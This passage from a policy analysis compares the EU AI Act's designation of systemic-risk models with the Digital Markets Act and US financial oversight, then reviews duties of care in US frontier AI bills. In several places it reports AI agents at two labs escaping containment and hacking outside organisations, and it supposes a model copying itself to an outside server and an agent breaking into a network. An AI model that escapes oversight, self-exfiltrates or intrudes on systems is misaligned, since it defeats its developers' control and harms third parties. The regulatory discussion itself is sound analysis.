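No presumption of high-impact capabilities applies, and the guidelines don't require the company to give notice. The Commission could learn about the model from the published scores, a customer's complaint or a Scientific Panel alert. It would then have to gather the evidence itself. Officials can demand documents, test the model and question the company's staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

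The model's compute and number of parameters are modest, but its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users all favour designation. The Commission should give the benchmark results more weight than the compute, which is only a proxy for capability. It should first check those results with tests the company hasn't seen, because a model can do well on public benchmarks after training on similar questions. If the model also matches the leaders on seven private tests, the case for designation is strong, but if it matches them on only two, the Commission would be relying mostly on the number of users.

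If the Commission informs the company of the designation on 1 March 2027, the duties start that day, and the company can request reassessment from 1 September. By then it might have a new reason, such as that the leading models now outperform its own on most of the tests. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation on 1 November, the company can't ask again until 1 May 2028.

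If the company trained the model further, using another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The company would then have to prove that its model did not belong in the category.

The first company had duties from the start of its project, while the second had none that anyone enforced until months after release. This delay does the most damage if the second company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. Designation could make the company assess the risks and improve its security, but the company couldn't take back the copies. Designation corrects under-inclusion better when people can use the model only through the company's servers.

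### What the Commission has done since August 2026

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but providers of models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to dozens of companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

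Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office was therefore already treating some companies as providers of such models, presumably because they had notified it. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. These could help it find capable models below the threshold, since customers may notice what a model can do before officials test it.

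The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of the members work in academia, and no country has more than three. They serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of interest, according to the Commission. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, worked on the proposed benchmark method, so the panel has relevant experience if the Commission returns to the qualitative criteria it postponed.

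Much of the panel's early work has concerned incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escaped their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every case of a model breaching containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed since. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on subjects such as evaluations and cyber risk.

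The Commission has not announced any designation, qualified alert or successful rebuttal. It also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. A rebuttal could have succeeded without outsiders knowing, because providers file their notices confidentially and Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on them. A list would at least let people see which well-known models were missing and ask why. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but the names of models already on sale are public.

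The Commission also has not publicly used its power to designate smaller models. In early 2025 a Commission spokesperson said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office could designate models based on capability. Pinsent Masons, the law firm that obtained the statement, thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider a widely used app like DeepSeek's for designation, whatever its compute (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). More than a year and a half later, the Commission has announced no such designation. It may have considered the model and found that it didn't qualify, but it has given no public reasons that would help other providers predict whether their models would be designated.

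The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, which neither the threshold nor designation was designed to settle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents from the two companies hacked outside organisations, and that the answer is unclear. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. The guidelines suggest that the Act does apply, because they start a model's lifecycle at its main training run and call for providers to manage its risks from then on. But a developer that never puts a model on the EU market could argue that it isn't a provider of that model, even if the model has passed 10^25 operations and hacked another company.

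## How have presumptions and designation powers worked in other laws?

Before the AI Act, the EU combined a rebuttable presumption with a designation power in the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms. The two laws share some key wording, so the Digital Markets Act is a good guide to how the Commission and the EU courts may handle disputes about AI models. The United States took a different approach after the 2008 financial crisis. Its Financial Stability Oversight Council used numeric thresholds only to decide which firms to examine, and then had to justify each designation itself. The council designated four firms this way, and none of them was still designated by the end of 2018.

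### How a platform becomes a gatekeeper

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2022), imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, stop a hotel from offering lower prices on its own website. To be a gatekeeper, a company must meet three requirements that call for judgment, and the law attaches a numeric presumption to each.

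| Requirement | When the law presumes that a company meets it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
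| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. In its notification, the company can argue that it "exceptionally" doesn't meet the three requirements for designation. The Commission can reject the arguments straight away if they don't "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it can open a market investigation. The Commission must also designate a company that meets the three requirements but not all the thresholds, after considering factors such as network effects and how hard it is for customers to leave.

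These thresholds should go out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold. Forty-five million people is about a tenth of the EU's population, and better algorithms don't change that share.

### Which services escaped

The Commission made its first decisions on 5 September 2023. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide-and-Seek*, it designated six companies for 22 services, all because they met the thresholds. It accepted the owners' arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without an investigation. It investigated four other services: Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations* reports that on 12 February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate any of the four.

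In that first round, seven of the 29 services that passed the thresholds, about a quarter, avoided designation. The success rate among contested services must have been higher, unless companies contested all 29. The Commission later accepted rebuttals for the advertising services of X and TikTok. In February 2026 it also decided not to designate two Apple services, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026). That makes eleven exemptions, which is a lot for a procedure that the law reserves for exceptional cases.

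Most of these services had many users but were small compared with their rivals. Bing handled less than 5% of monthly queries on the major search engines in the EU, and Edge accounted for 5.8% of page views in Europe. The business version of iMessage carried less than 0.2% of the messages between businesses and customers on comparable apps. Wolters Kluwer notes that all the usage figures were below 10% and suggests that companies above that level may hesitate to contest designation. The Commission's decisions have in effect created a second threshold based on market share, which isn't in the Digital Markets Act. Something similar could happen under the AI Act if the Commission keeps exempting models that trail the leaders by more than a certain number of points.

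The Commission has not always treated similar arguments alike. Samsung argued that its browser didn't lock users in and gave it no leverage over other markets, and the Commission agreed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made much the same arguments, but the Commission rejected them. The different outcomes may have been right, since TikTok had 125 million users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold. But a company reading the two decisions would have had trouble telling which arguments were worth making.

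A competitor can also go to court over a decision not to designate. The browser company Opera sued to have Microsoft Edge designated as a gatekeeper and lost in September 2026, about two and a half years after the Commission had decided not to designate Edge (Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). Opera had a commercial reason to sue, unlike most people whom a wrongly exempted AI model might endanger.

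### How much proof a company needs

ByteDance was the first company to get a ruling on the presumption. It sued in November 2023, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case eight months later under an expedited procedure.

ByteDance admitted that it met the numeric thresholds, but argued that its market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. It also argued that its users weren't locked in, because many also used rival apps, and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google rather than an entrenched power. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the judgment, the court thought that ByteDance's global value reflected its capacity to make money from its European users. It also thought that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown to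 half the size of Facebook and Instagram, even after rivals copied its main features.

For AI, the most important part of the ruling is its standard of proof. In *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), the General Court of the European Union rejected ByteDance's view that raising doubts should be enough to trigger an investigation. Instead, a company's evidence has to cast doubt on the presumptions with "a high degree of plausibility". That is a high standard, but the court added that a company need not conclusively disprove a presumption at this stage. It also allowed arguments that aren't expressed in figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumptions.

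The court based its reading on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The AI Act's provision on rebuttals uses only "exceptionally", while "manifestly" comes from the Commission's nonbinding guidelines. A provider of a model above 10^25 operations should still expect to need strong evidence that its model doesn't belong in the category, but a court might not set exactly the same standard. The AI Act's procedure also lacks a separate market investigation between the initial review of the arguments and the final decision. A court could require the provider to prove its whole case at once, or it could find it unfair to demand so much without a fuller inquiry.

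ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, and a Commission lawyer replied that some groups of users could still depend on TikTok (Foo (2026), in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). On 15 October, an Advocate General, whose opinions advise the court but don't bind it, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that the opinion keeps the standard of "a high degree of plausibility" but adds that the Commission has to investigate before it can reject a company's arguments that meet the standard.

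Schrepel, a critic of the Act, objects that this standard has no basis in competition law, where the authority normally has to prove its case. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase only in the ByteDance ruling itself. Verfassungsblog (2024) also describes the ruling as reversing the burden of proof. That description is fair, but the legislature reversed the burden deliberately, because earlier competition cases had required long investigations of complicated facts.

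According to Schrepel, the Advocate General also thinks a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. This part of the opinion would cause more trouble if courts applied it to AI. A platform has years of usage data when it notifies, but an AI developer that gives notice before training has only a forecast, so a strict reading would exclude the test results that matter most.

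In July 2026, Apple lost its challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The General Court held that the versions of the App Store on different Apple devices are one service, because they all connect app developers with users (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). This makes it harder for companies to get below a threshold by counting versions of a product separately. A month earlier, however, an EU court had partly sided with Meta against the Commission in another dispute under the Act (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026)).

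### Designation below the numbers

The Commission has made much less use of its power to designate services that do not meet all the thresholds. Its first case was iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users, according to RTÉ, but too few end users. The Commission opened an investigation on 5 September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. The law's target for completing the investigation was 12 months, according to Pinsent Masons.

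The iPadOS case was easy in some ways, because Apple was already a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system and iPadOS missed only part of a two-part test. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure, are a better test of the power, because the Act's user thresholds suit consumer platforms and cloud companies sell mainly to other businesses. The Commission opened its investigations on 18 November 2025. It provisionally found that the two services were important gateways, partly because customers are locked in and switching is expensive (TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*). The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) dates that finding to 25 June 2026. By October, the Commission planned to designate both in November, according to *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären* (Dobler, 2026).

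In both cases the Commission had a good substitute for the missing number. It could count business customers or rank cloud companies by size. The AI Office will have a harder time with a small, capable model, because the main evidence will be capability tests that experts can reasonably interpret in different ways.

### The American council that had to prove its case

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the near-collapse of the insurer AIG showed that a non-bank firm could endanger the financial system. The council consists mainly of the heads of the federal financial regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. It can vote, by a two-thirds majority, to put a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's financial distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

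In 2012 the council published guidance that divided its work into three stages. The first was a numeric screen, which selected firms that had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt or assets worth 15 times equity. In the second stage, staff studied the information that regulators already had, and in the third they asked the firm for more. If the council proposed a designation, the firm could ask for a hearing before the final vote. Meeting the screen's thresholds created no presumption that a firm should be designated, so even a very large firm did not have to rebut one.

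The council designated AIG and the finance company GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife had about $900 billion in assets, 18 times the first threshold. It sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation.

The judge found three faults in the council's reasoning. First, the council's guidance said it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences. It denied having changed its approach, so it gave no reasons for the change. Second, it described how much other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating how much they would lose or how those losses would destabilise the market. Third, it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although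 the Supreme Court had held in 2015 that an agency told to do what is "appropriate" normally has to consider costs.

The first fault was avoidable, since the council could have changed its guidance openly. The second is more serious for any regulator of rare disasters. A council that waits until it can predict the losses from a crisis will probably act too late, and AIG had looked sound not long before its rescue. But without some estimate, officials could designate almost any big firm by imagining a bad enough collapse. The Commission's guidelines on AI are similar to the council's approach in one respect. Under them, officials disregard a provider's safeguards when classifying its model, so they don't first have to estimate how likely those safeguards are to fail.

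The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new president, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. The council released GE Capital from designation in June 2016, AIG in September 2017, and Prudential in October 2018. Prudential was no smaller than when the council designated it, but the council's membership had changed, and it now viewed the same kind of risk differently.

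In 2019 the council made the power harder to use. It promised to deal first with risky activities across the industry, and to designate a firm only after assessing how likely the firm was to fall into distress and finding that the benefits justified the costs. It also dropped the numeric screen. In 2023, under President Biden, the council removed most of these conditions but still designated no firms. It designated no other firms in the ten years after it designated MetLife.

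### What courts asked of the regulator

The judges in both cases found mistakes in the regulator's reasoning. The Commission's mistakes about TikTok didn't change the outcome, because ByteDance hadn't overcome the presumption, but the council lost over its mistakes about MetLife because it had no presumption to rely on. Besides saving staff time, a numeric presumption therefore protects a regulator from losing in court when its reasoning is good but imperfect, and puts the burden of uncertainty on the company.

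That protection helps a small regulator like the AI Office, but it also lets poor reasoning go uncorrected. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the Commission designates a model below that threshold, its position will be closer to the council's, and it will have to explain why the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It should also follow its own published guidelines or explain any departure from them, since EU courts generally expect this of the Commission, much as Collyer did of the council.

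Earlier decisions give companies less help. In the ByteDance case, the General Court said that the Commission must assess each case individually and isn't bound by its decisions about other companies. A developer that copies a rival's successful arguments could therefore still lose.

### Did the threat of designation change conduct?

GE Capital is the clearest example of a designated firm shrinking. In 2015 its parent company announced it would sell most of the business, and GE Capital's assets fell by more than half before the council released it. MetLife announced in January 2016, while its lawsuit was pending, that it would separate much of its American retail business, and said the higher capital requirements of a designated firm could put that business at a disadvantage. Both companies had other commercial reasons for these changes, so designation probably wasn't the only cause. Shrinking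 also served the law's purpose, because a smaller firm does less damage when it fails.

These firms reacted to being designated, so their behavior is weaker evidence of how firms behave when they only fear designation. The council lifted Prudential's designation even though the company hadn't shrunk. Once the council stopped designating firms, the threat of designation can't have had much effect on anyone.

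Platforms show little sign of having shrunk to avoid the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report* counted seven gatekeepers in May 2026, one more than in 2023. A platform would have to give up millions of customers to fall below the thresholds, and would lose more that way than by complying. An AI developer can often get below a compute threshold while giving up much less.

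### Companies last longer than models

Even the quickest of these decisions took about two months.

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Notification, 3 July 2023 | Designated, 5 September 2023 | 9 weeks |
| Apple Ads and Apple Maps | Notification, 27 November 2025 | Cleared, 5 February 2026 | 10 weeks |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Investigation, 5 September 2023 | Cleared, 12 February 2024 | 5 months |
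| iPadOS | Investigation, 5 September 2023 | Designated, 29 April 2024 | Nearly 8 months |
| AWS and Azure | Investigation, 18 November 2025 | Provisional finding, 25 June 2026 | 7 months |
| MetLife | Third stage of review, July 2013 | Designated, December 2014 | 17 months |

Delays like these are tolerable for a company or a platform but a bigger problem for AI models, which change faster. MetLife was still in much the same business after 17 months, and TikTok will still exist when the Court of Justice rules on its 2023 designation. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute had published results for that model's successor. If the Commission took as long over a small model as it took over iPadOS, the developer could replace the model before the decision, and the Commission would have to start again with the new one.

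A late decision about an old model would still have some value if many people kept using it. But the Digital Markets Act's test for a durable position, which relies on three years of user numbers, does not suit a product that may lead its field for three months. The Act's requirement to review designations at least every three years would also be far too slow.

The presumption suits this speed better than the designation power, because it applies to each new model as soon as its compute passes the threshold, and the duties continue while the provider contests its classification. Designation would work better if the Commission set itself a deadline, which the AI Act doesn't impose. The 45-working-day limit made the Commission decide about TikTok in nine weeks. The Commission could also reuse its tests, so that officials examining a successor model would only have to check what had changed.

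Lawmakers could instead attach duties to something that lasts longer than a model, such as the company or the service. The EU does this in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). That designation can stay in place when OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, but because it depends on user numbers, it would miss a dangerous model with few users.

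## What duties of care have frontier AI bills proposed?

Thresholds, presumptions and designations determine which models or companies a law covers, but the law must also specify what those companies have to do. Several American bills have proposed a duty of care, which requires a company to take the precautions a reasonable company would take. Lawyers call terms such as "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" open-textured because the legislature leaves someone else to decide what they require in each case.

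A duty of reasonable care can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the legislature voted. Suppose a developer learns that its model can copy itself to an outside server, and an engineer could prevent this in an afternoon. A statute that listed ten required tests might not cover the problem, but a developer that ignored it would almost certainly not have taken reasonable care. If the repair would instead take four months and might not work, the developer has to guess whether the law requires it to delay the release.

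### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators changed its main duty several times. An early version exempted a developer from most of the bill if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its planned model would have a hazardous capability. A marked-up copy on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, shows that legislators replaced this test with a requirement that the developer "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to having one.

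The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to decide this before training, although only training could reveal what the model could do. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

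The committee also tightened the ban on dangerous releases. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain from" releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. After consulting a dictionary, the committee worried that this wording only required developers to try not to release the model, so it wrote a plain prohibition.

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm.

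The change matters most when a careful developer's model is used to cause harm anyway. Suppose a company runs every test that experts recommend and finds nothing wrong, but a year later someone uses the model in an attack that no expert had predicted. Under the earlier wording, a court might have asked whether it was ever reasonable for the company to give an assurance that turned out to be wrong. Under the August wording, the court would ask mainly about the company's precautions, which were good.

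The amended bill reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm before releasing a model. It would also have banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm. The ban doesn't mention care, so on a literal reading a developer could take every sensible precaution and still break it. A court might have avoided that result by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time.

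The bill gave courts four things to consider when judging care:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have given a company a concrete benchmark, but it would have excused poor practice if the whole industry was careless.

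SB 1047 would also have required developers to turn the standard into rules of their own. Each protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had met them. From 2027, a state agency would have added yearly guidance on the duties. The duty would therefore have become more specific over time, but a company could not have satisfied it just by writing a weak protocol and following it.

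The bill defined "critical harm" partly in numbers. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from certain crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". It also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

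The fine for a first violation could be up to 10% of the market price of the compute used to train the model, and the fine for a later one up to 30%. A developer that spent $1 billion on compute therefore risked a fine of $100 million and then $300 million. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek these fines only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a reckless release caused neither, the developer would not have been fined, but a court could still have ordered it to stop.

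Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had raised $230 million, warned that it would harm American innovation. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on users who intended harm, since a developer could not foresee every misuse. The Assembly committee replied to critics generally that the requirements were "not onerous", because developers already claimed to assess risks in similar ways. That is a good answer about cost, but the duty would still have made a difference, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

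### What the veto objected to

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mostly to the rule for deciding which models the bill covered. He thought smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

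Newsom's complaint about basic functions applies more to the bill's fixed duties, such as the yearly audit, than to its duty of care. What counts as reasonable care depends on the danger, so a developer whose model posed little risk could have met that duty by doing little. Newsom did not criticise the words "reasonable care", and he agreed that California should require safety protocols without waiting for a catastrophe.

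A year later, California's SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the general duty of care. Following the message literally would have meant nearly the opposite, keeping the duty and changing the threshold.

### From care to disclosure

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this change partly to the controversy over SB 1047, after which bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 still mentions care, but only in the legislature's findings, which explain the law's purpose and impose no duties. There the legislature states that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care" (AGORA copy).

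Suppose a company's safety plan for biological weapons consists of one short test, while its competitors spend weeks on expert trials. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have cited the competitors' plans as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes such a plan and runs the test would probably comply on that subject, because the statute sets no minimum quality for the plan.

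Late amendments narrowed SB 53 further. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm. The maximum is now $1 million. Legislators also exempted false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". SB 53 therefore uses "reasonable" to give the developer a defence, rather than to define its duty to the public as SB 1047 did.

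Legislators also made the definition of harm more exact at the same time. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes SB 53's threshold as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage, and the 50-person threshold also applies to deaths. SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, but uses it to determine which risks a company must write about, not which models it may release.

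New York kept a duty of care for longer. The RAISE Act, as passed by its legislature in June 2025, required "appropriate safeguards" and barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the ban with California's framework duty.

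Illinois followed the same approach but added a yearly independent audit. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but legislators removed them from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois audit tests whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, which leaves room to overlook minor failures. An auditor may also have to give a good report to a company that closely followed a poor framework.

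| Bill | Main numbers in its duties and definition of harm | Main words left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | $500 million in damage; 72 hours to report an incident | "Reasonable care"; "unreasonable risk"; "appropriate safeguards"; "mass casualties" |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion; 15 days to report most incidents | "Foreseeable and material" risk; false statements excused if "reasonable under the circumstances" |
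| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 people or $1 billion; 72 hours | "Unreasonable risk"; "appropriate safeguards" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 people or $1 billion; 72 hours | "Foreseeable and material" risk; "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; one audit a year | Whether the developer "substantially complied" |

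The surviving words determine matters such as which risks a framework must cover and when the time limit for reporting an incident begins. None requires a regulator to decide the broader question of whether releasing a model was reasonable. Ordinary negligence law still requires everyone to take reasonable care, so a victim could sue a developer, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a sound argument against a long list of required tests, but a weaker one against a duty of care, which lawmakers don't have to rewrite whenever the technology changes.

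By September 2026, a large coalition wanted Congress to require more than disclosure. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies. They cited that summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight and broke into other organisations' systems. California's disclosure law was already in force, so it evidently wasn't enough to prevent the incidents. A duty of reasonable care might not have prevented them either, since the developers may have thought their containment was reasonable.

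### The federal proposals of 2026

The first major federal proposal of 2026, the Great American AI Act, largely copied the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. The draft uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million to determine who is covered, and it again lets the company decide much of what its framework requires.

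The draft would also have preempted, or blocked, state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption clause. The existing state laws require much the same paperwork as the draft, so losing them would matter less than losing future state laws, which the draft would replace with little federal duty.

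On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, argued that Congress shouldn't write detailed rules and make them permanent. He wanted independent verifiers to compete with one another and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Such a system moves much of the judgment from the developer to the verifier, so it works only if developers can't pick the most lenient verifier.

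Trahan later revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

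| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the government would decide |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Whether a model is dangerous enough to block, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | What the safety standards are, whether a model meets them, and whether it is too dangerous to release |

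All three rely on an official's judgment where SB 1047 relied on the developer to take care. The official has to decide quickly, before the model is released and without knowing how it will behave in use.

These decisions can differ even when the evidence is the same. Suppose evaluators are evenly divided on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the doubts were resolved, and the developer would lose money while the model stayed off the market. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless the government was convinced enough to step in, so the public would be exposed to any danger while officials decided.

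The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Under it, Hashim and colleagues report, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a bound might well be a number, but officials would have to choose it, and someone would need a reliable way to measure capability. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, another phrase whose meaning depends on judgment.

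In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the Act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that posed "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so until then the government could stop a model but would have no binding standards to judge it against.

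### The SAFE AI Act's liability provision

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a developer is liable no matter how careful it was, this is strict liability rather than a duty of care. A court would then have to decide whether the model caused the harm and whether the action was unintended, but not which precautions were reasonable.

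In Calfee and Craswell's model, this removes the effect of legal uncertainty. The chance of having to pay, F(x), is always 1, so the firm's payoff is its benefit minus the expected harm, B(x) − L(x), which is highest at the level of risk that is best for society. The firm then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions that courts don't know about.

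The result depends on the company's ability to pay. In the earlier example, a precaution against a $10 billion disaster prevented $10 million of expected harm. A company with $4 billion in assets can't lose more than $4 billion, so the same precaution would save it only $4 million. If the precaution cost $6 million, the company would have a financial reason to skip it. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem if insurers would cover such large losses.

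Applying the word "unintended" would still require judgment. If a user tells an AI agent to obtain a document by any means and the agent breaks into a company's network, a court would have to decide whether the user intended the break-in. The provision also seems better suited to models that act on their own than to people who deliberately misuse them, because an attacker who asks a model for help and gets it intended that result.

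Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so the provision could change. If they added a defence for developers that took reasonable care, courts would again have to decide what counted as reasonable. Another House Democrat had already proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

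### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of the one in state laws, so the bill would cover more models than the state laws do. But it would let the government stop a model only in narrow circumstances.

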